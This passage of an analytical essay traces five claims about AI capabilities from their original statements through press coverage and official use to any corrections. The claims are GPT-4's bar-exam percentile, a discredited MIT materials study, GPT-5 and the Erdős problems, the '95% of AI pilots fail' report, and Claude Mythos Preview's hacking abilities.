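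Testing a closed model can also be cheap. Running Astra on all 50 physics problems with web access cost $116, or about $2.30 each. Repeating the test later is harder, because once OpenAI withdraws that version, nobody outside the company will be able to check the result.

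## Single claims followed from paper to press to politics

OpenAI's best-known test result for GPT-4 was hard to check because the company gave a percentile for the US bar exam without explaining where it came from. Journalists and lawyers repeated it anyway. Tracing a claim from the original statement to the headline, the official who used it and any correction can show who dropped the qualifications, which counting human-like verbs or alarming words cannot do. Records of most of these steps survive for five claims made between 2023 and 2026.

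### GPT-4 and the bar exam

In March 2023, OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* that GPT-4 had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers, with a score "in the top 10% of test takers". GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored 213, at about the 10th percentile.

Outside researchers gave GPT-4 the exam and explained in detail how they arrived at the score, but the percentile is harder to explain. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found no source for it in OpenAI's report. The National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the exam, doesn't publish percentiles. But the outside researchers had written in a footnote to a draft of their paper that GPT-4 would approach the 90th percentile on a chart "generally available online".

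The best-known charts of this kind come from Illinois. On the February 2019 chart, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the exam in February failed it in July, so they are easier to beat. The median score was about 264 in February and 282 in July. GPT-4's score is at about the 68th percentile on the July chart. The claim seems to rest on a February chart. This is an inference, but the numbers fit it.

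Martínez also estimated how GPT-4 compared with stronger groups:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who took the exam in July | 68th percentile | 86th | 48th |
| People taking it for the first time | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time takers who passed | 48th | 69th | 15th |

Each row compares the same GPT-4 score with a different group of test takers. Suppose 27 of every 100 first-time takers fail. If GPT-4 beats 62 of the 100, it beats all 27 who failed and 35 of the 73 who passed, or 48%. These estimates assume that scores follow a bell curve. Martínez gives the 48th percentile in his text but the 45th in a table. The essay column is the least certain, because he also questioned how the researchers had graded the essays. When he ran the multiple-choice half himself, he got the same score they did.

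GPT-4 did pass the bar exam. According to Tech Brew (2024), the 297 points that the outside researchers reported would be enough in every US jurisdiction that uses the exam. OpenAI could have accurately announced that GPT-4 had passed when its predecessor had failed badly, and that would still have been remarkable. But "top 10%" went beyond the evidence OpenAI had published, and the company made it worse by calling its percentile estimates conservative. Its own results also gave reason to doubt the claim, because half of the bar exam is written answers and GPT-4 had scored between the 8th and 22nd percentiles on a school exam in English literature.

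The legal press used stronger words. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* took the figure from the outside researchers. Oranje wrote in *AI and the Bar Exam*, in the bar examiners' own magazine, that OpenAI had announced a 90th-percentile score on the Multistate Bar Examination, which is only the multiple-choice half. This mistake happened to make the claim more accurate, since GPT-4 was at the 86th percentile of July takers on that half. Oranje wrote that he was disappointed it hadn't got a perfect score.

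Martínez's analysis reached the news within months. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reported in 2023 that he put GPT-4 near the 68th percentile and that the original researchers rejected his conclusion. A journal published the work in 2024, which led to more coverage, including Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*. Both percentiles describe a model from 2023, so they don't show what AI can do in legal work now.

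### The materials study that MIT disowned

Martínez could check OpenAI's percentile against public exam charts, but outsiders had no similar data for checking the experiment in *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024). Toner-Rodgers, an economics doctoral student at MIT, wrote that a large, unnamed US company had introduced an AI tool to 1,018 scientists in random order. According to the paper, those with the tool discovered 44% more materials, and patent filings rose by 39%. The best researchers nearly doubled their output while the bottom third gained little, and 82% of the scientists became less satisfied with their work.

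The paper spread quickly. Dugan and Lahart, in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, report that someone cited it in testimony to Congress in November 2024, the month it appeared. Nature covered it on 3 December in *A firm randomly assigned its scientists AI* (2024). Then Lahart (2024), in *New Study Shows AI Made Some Workers More Productive*, quoted two leading MIT economists in the Wall Street Journal. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate who doubts that AI will do much for productivity, called the research "fantastic", and the more optimistic David Autor said he was "floored". Their praise carried weight because the results contradicted both men's views, but it was not an outside check, because both were the student's mentors.

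On 5 January 2025 Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, emailed Acemoglu and Autor with doubts. The tool seemed to him too good for when the company had supposedly introduced it. He also knew of only two US materials companies with that many scientists, 3M and Corning, and thought that any company with such a tool would boast about it. The two professors took the case to MIT's disciplinary committee in February, and the university reviewed it in confidence.

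The public heard nothing until May, and people kept using the paper. Daniel (2025) promoted it on an MIT website in *Will AI help or hurt workers?*, five days after Elkan's email. On 27 March the Congressional Research Service, which prepares research for the US Congress, summarised it in *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work* (2025). The brief gave the 44% as a finding and didn't mention that no journal had yet reviewed the paper. Five days later Lagarde (2025), the president of the European Central Bank, cited it in *The transformative power of AI* as one of three studies suggesting that AI helps strong performers most, and concluded that inequality among workers was likely to rise.

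MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (16 May 2025) states that the university has "no confidence in the veracity of the research". Acemoglu and Autor added that nobody should rely on the findings in academic or public discussion. MIT hasn't published what its review found. Dugan and Lahart write that Toner-Rodgers appears to have invented the whole study. Corning and 3M both told the reporters they had not run such an experiment. The number of research teams fell from 421 in one draft to 221 in a draft five months later. Toner-Rodgers did not answer the reporters' questions, but he had told fellow students that the data were real and that he had faked only the agreement to use them.

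Some of these readers corrected what they had published, and others did not. The Congressional Research Service issued a new version of its brief, also dated 16 May, leaving out the study and explaining why. In March the brief's author had contrasted two studies in which less experienced workers gained most with a third in which the most productive did. The May version kept only the first two, so it no longer reported conflicting results. Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025) had used the paper at length in April. The editors kept the text, put an asterisk at every reference to the research and explained the problem at the top. Lagarde's speech still cited the paper without correction in July 2026. The two other studies she cited, on running a business and on investing, may still support her point, but she has no other source for what she said about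 scientific research. MIT's own notice was also uncorrected in January 2026.

The journalists and officials described the paper accurately and kept nearly all its qualifications, so Sumner and colleagues' method of comparing news with the original article would have found very little exaggeration. MIT's statement removes one piece of evidence that AI helps scientists and leaves the question as open as it was before November 2024, but it does not show that AI fails to help them.

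### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

MIT took more than four months to make its doubts public. In October 2025, the mathematician Thomas Bloom corrected a claim by OpenAI shortly after it appeared, because he ran the website the claim relied on.

Bloom's site lists 1,103 mathematical problems posed by Paul Erdős and records which have known solutions. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* describes the first post about GPT-5's work on them as modest. Another mathematician, Mark Sellke, then wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and had made significant partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, changed this to a claim that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems that had been open for decades. The Decoder reported that other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim.

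Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the ten problems, which Bloom had listed as open on the website because he didn't know about those papers. Weil's phrase "found solutions" could have meant finding existing papers, but calling the problems "previously unsolved" implied that GPT-5 had produced the proofs itself. He later deleted the post.

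Most press coverage came after Bloom's reply, so it focused on the correction. Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025) answered the question in its title with "Well…", and Sherwood News' *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend only to be smacked down* gave the outcome in the headline. Readers of these articles learned of the claim and its refutation together.

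GPT-5 had found ten existing solutions that Bloom, who catalogues the problems, had missed. That is useful to mathematicians even though it proves nothing new. The episode shows only what GPT-5 had done by October 2025. AI systems have since solved problems that really were open, including the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026. Weil's post was still hype, since he had no such proofs when he wrote it. But people who quote Bloom's reply today to show that AI can only look up old mathematics are wrong, and the reply was weak evidence for that claim even in 2025.

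### "95% of AI pilots fail"

Two months before Weil's post, a statistic spread that made AI look worse than the evidence justified. It came from *The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 report by NANDA, a project at the MIT Media Lab. Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) quotes NANDA as writing that just 5% of "integrated AI pilots" were extracting millions in value, while the vast majority had "no measurable P&L [profit and loss] impact".

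On 18 August, *MIT report* (Estrada, 2025) gave Fortune's readers a shorter version of the claim, under a headline saying that 95% of generative AI pilots at companies were failing. Virtualization Review's summary was that 95% of organisations were seeing no business return. These claims differ because a company can run several pilots, and a pilot can be useful without measurably changing the company's profits. If an insurer tries out a tool that saves each claims handler two hours a week, and the handlers use the time to answer customers more carefully, the insurer's accounts might not change that year. That pilot would fit NANDA's description of having no measurable impact, but Fortune's headline would class it as a failure.

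BigDATAwire objects to this definition because NANDA counted pilots without sustained profit gains as failures even if they brought some benefit. The same article also reports NANDA's finding that about 67% of projects with outside partners reached deployment, compared with about 33% of those that companies built themselves. If a third to two-thirds of projects were deployed, a 95% failure rate can only be about profits. NANDA is partly to blame for the confusion because, according to BigDATAwire, the report itself contains the broad claim that 95% of company AI projects fail, with little explanation of how NANDA calculated the figure.

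It is also unclear what the 5% is a share of. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) traces it to the part of a chart that covers "task-specific" tools. The chart also covers general-purpose language models, which 40% had successfully put into use, and Futuriom considers that a decent success rate. The chart doesn't give the sample sizes or explain how the groups relate, which could greatly change what the 5% means. If 20 out of 100 companies run a pilot and five succeed, the success rate is 5% among all the companies but 25% among those that ran a pilot.

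The sample also offers little reassurance. OODA Loop's *95% of generative AI pilots at companies are failing*, a brief that repeats the opening of Estrada's article, reports that NANDA interviewed 150 leaders, surveyed 350 employees and analysed 300 public AI projects. These are respectable numbers, but none is a count of pilots with audited results. If the 5% success rate came from a smaller group within the sample, it could be very imprecise. For example, if two of 40 pilots succeeded, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 17%.

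Investors took the report as bad news about AI in general and sold shares. Three days after Estrada's article, Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) explained that this was "not exactly what the research said". Fortune had helped to spread the claim, and the headline of its correction repeated the 95% figure.

Even in August 2025, the published evidence didn't support the headline as a statement about whether generative AI works. This doesn't mean that most pilots succeeded. Many may have disappointed the companies that paid for them, but NANDA's report can't establish how many.

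### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it showed "a leap" in the ability to find and exploit software flaws. The company withheld the model from the public and gave it to selected organisations to secure their own systems through Project Glasswing, a programme with up to $100 million in credits. At first, most outsiders had to judge the claim without being able to use the model.

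Some policy researchers accepted the claim in full. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* states, without attributing the claim to Anthropic, that the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* urges policymakers to treat the model as a national security risk, but notes that the evidence came from both Anthropic's tests and independent ones, and that models had already shown sophisticated hacking skills in 2025.

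Others suspected a sales pitch. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a first reaction that it "smells overhyped to me", partly because Anthropic wouldn't let outsiders evaluate the model and hadn't made clear people's role in its discoveries. In April those were fair reasons to wait for more evidence, but they weren't evidence that the claim was false.

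The best-documented official response to the announcement came from the British government's AI Security Institute, which did get to test the model. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* calls Mythos Preview "a step up over previous frontier models" at a time when such abilities were already improving rapidly. Quinn's report included the researchers' main reservation, that they couldn't tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

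By June there was enough public evidence for a wider review. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, separates finding a flaw from exploiting it, two abilities that Anthropic had put in one sentence. Finding a flaw might mean noticing a line of code that mishandles the computer's memory. To exploit it, an attacker must also work out the exact input that turns this mistake into control of the machine.

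Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests of exploitation into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: three to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five). Sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests. Epoch AI found two explanations. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, instead of the stronger one that Anthropic released to its partners in April. Several of the tests were also too easy for both models to show a difference.

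The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. At 21 notable organisations, reports of serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. Nobody has separated the effect of a better tool from the effect of the surge in spending on the search that Project Glasswing also brought. A company that searches much harder will find more flaws even with the tool it already has.

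Epoch AI's counter-example is curl, a widely used program for transferring data, whose maintainers had already checked its code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this to mean that older models were already very good at finding flaws, but curl may also have had too few flaws left for even a much better model to find many. Users did report that Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms, which matters when engineers have to check every one.

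Anthropic's claim of a leap was therefore right about exploitation but unproven about discovery, and calling the whole announcement hype would understate the model's abilities. Wiblin released an explainer video within days of the announcement. He later answered critics in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, saying he was "50/50" on whether people had overstated what the model could do. His view is close to what the June evidence supports, though for a different reason. In September, OpenAI judged that its own Astra model could break into well-protected systems, which adds newer evidence on the question the British researchers left open.

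### Where the qualifications went missing

Most of these articles have no audience figures, so the last column of the table compares where each claim appeared with where the correction appeared. "Not traced" means that no record of official use was found, though an official may still have used the claim.

| Claim | Where the qualification went missing | Who dropped it | Official or political use | Did the correction travel as far? |
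|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in the top 10% on the bar exam | In the launch report, which gave a percentile without its source or comparison group | OpenAI | Bar examiners' magazine; politicians not traced | Partly; it made the news in 2023 and again in 2024 |
| AI led scientists to discover 44% more materials | Mostly nowhere; the data were unreliable from the start | Toner-Rodgers was responsible for the data; the congressional brief left out that the paper was unreviewed | Testimony to Congress, congressional brief, central bank speech | Unevenly; Congress got a corrected brief, but the speech stayed the same |
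| GPT-5 solved ten open Erdős problems | Between "listed as open" and "previously unsolved" | Kevin Weil of OpenAI | Not traced | Yes, and probably further |
| 95% of AI pilots fail | Between "no measurable P&L impact" and "failing" | NANDA, then Fortune's headline | Not traced | Partly; the correction repeated the figure in its headline |
| Mythos Preview is a leap in hacking ability | Where Anthropic joined finding and exploiting flaws, and later where sceptics mixed up two versions | Anthropic, CSIS and some sceptics | Tests by a British government institute | No single correction; the June review confirmed half of the claim |

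In every row, the exaggeration started with the people who made the claim. Journalists made some of it worse, with words like "aces" and "failing", but rarely invented it. Sumner and colleagues found a similar pattern in health news.

Five cases can't show how often this happens. They are well documented because somebody disputed them in public. When a claim reaches a headline with its caveats intact, nobody writes a correction, so it would never make a list like this one. Exaggerations that nobody checks are also missing. Senator Hawley's description of the BERT study was nearly one of these, since no one at the hearing corrected it. The mix of four claims in AI's favour and one against it also results from selection, so it isn't evidence of which kind is more common. To estimate a rate, researchers would have to collect every claim about what AI can do from, say, one month of company announcements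 and papers, and follow them all forward, including the dull and accurate ones.

The cases suggest that correcting a claim depends on access to the evidence behind it. Bloom kept the list of problems, so he could answer Weil almost at once. Martínez needed only old exam charts and some statistics. Epoch AI could not sort out the claims about Mythos Preview until two months later, after organisations with access to the model had tested it. The materials study depended on records that no outsider had seen, and about six months passed between its release and MIT's statement. The 95% figure still has no proper correction, because NANDA has never explained the calculation well enough for anyone to repeat it.
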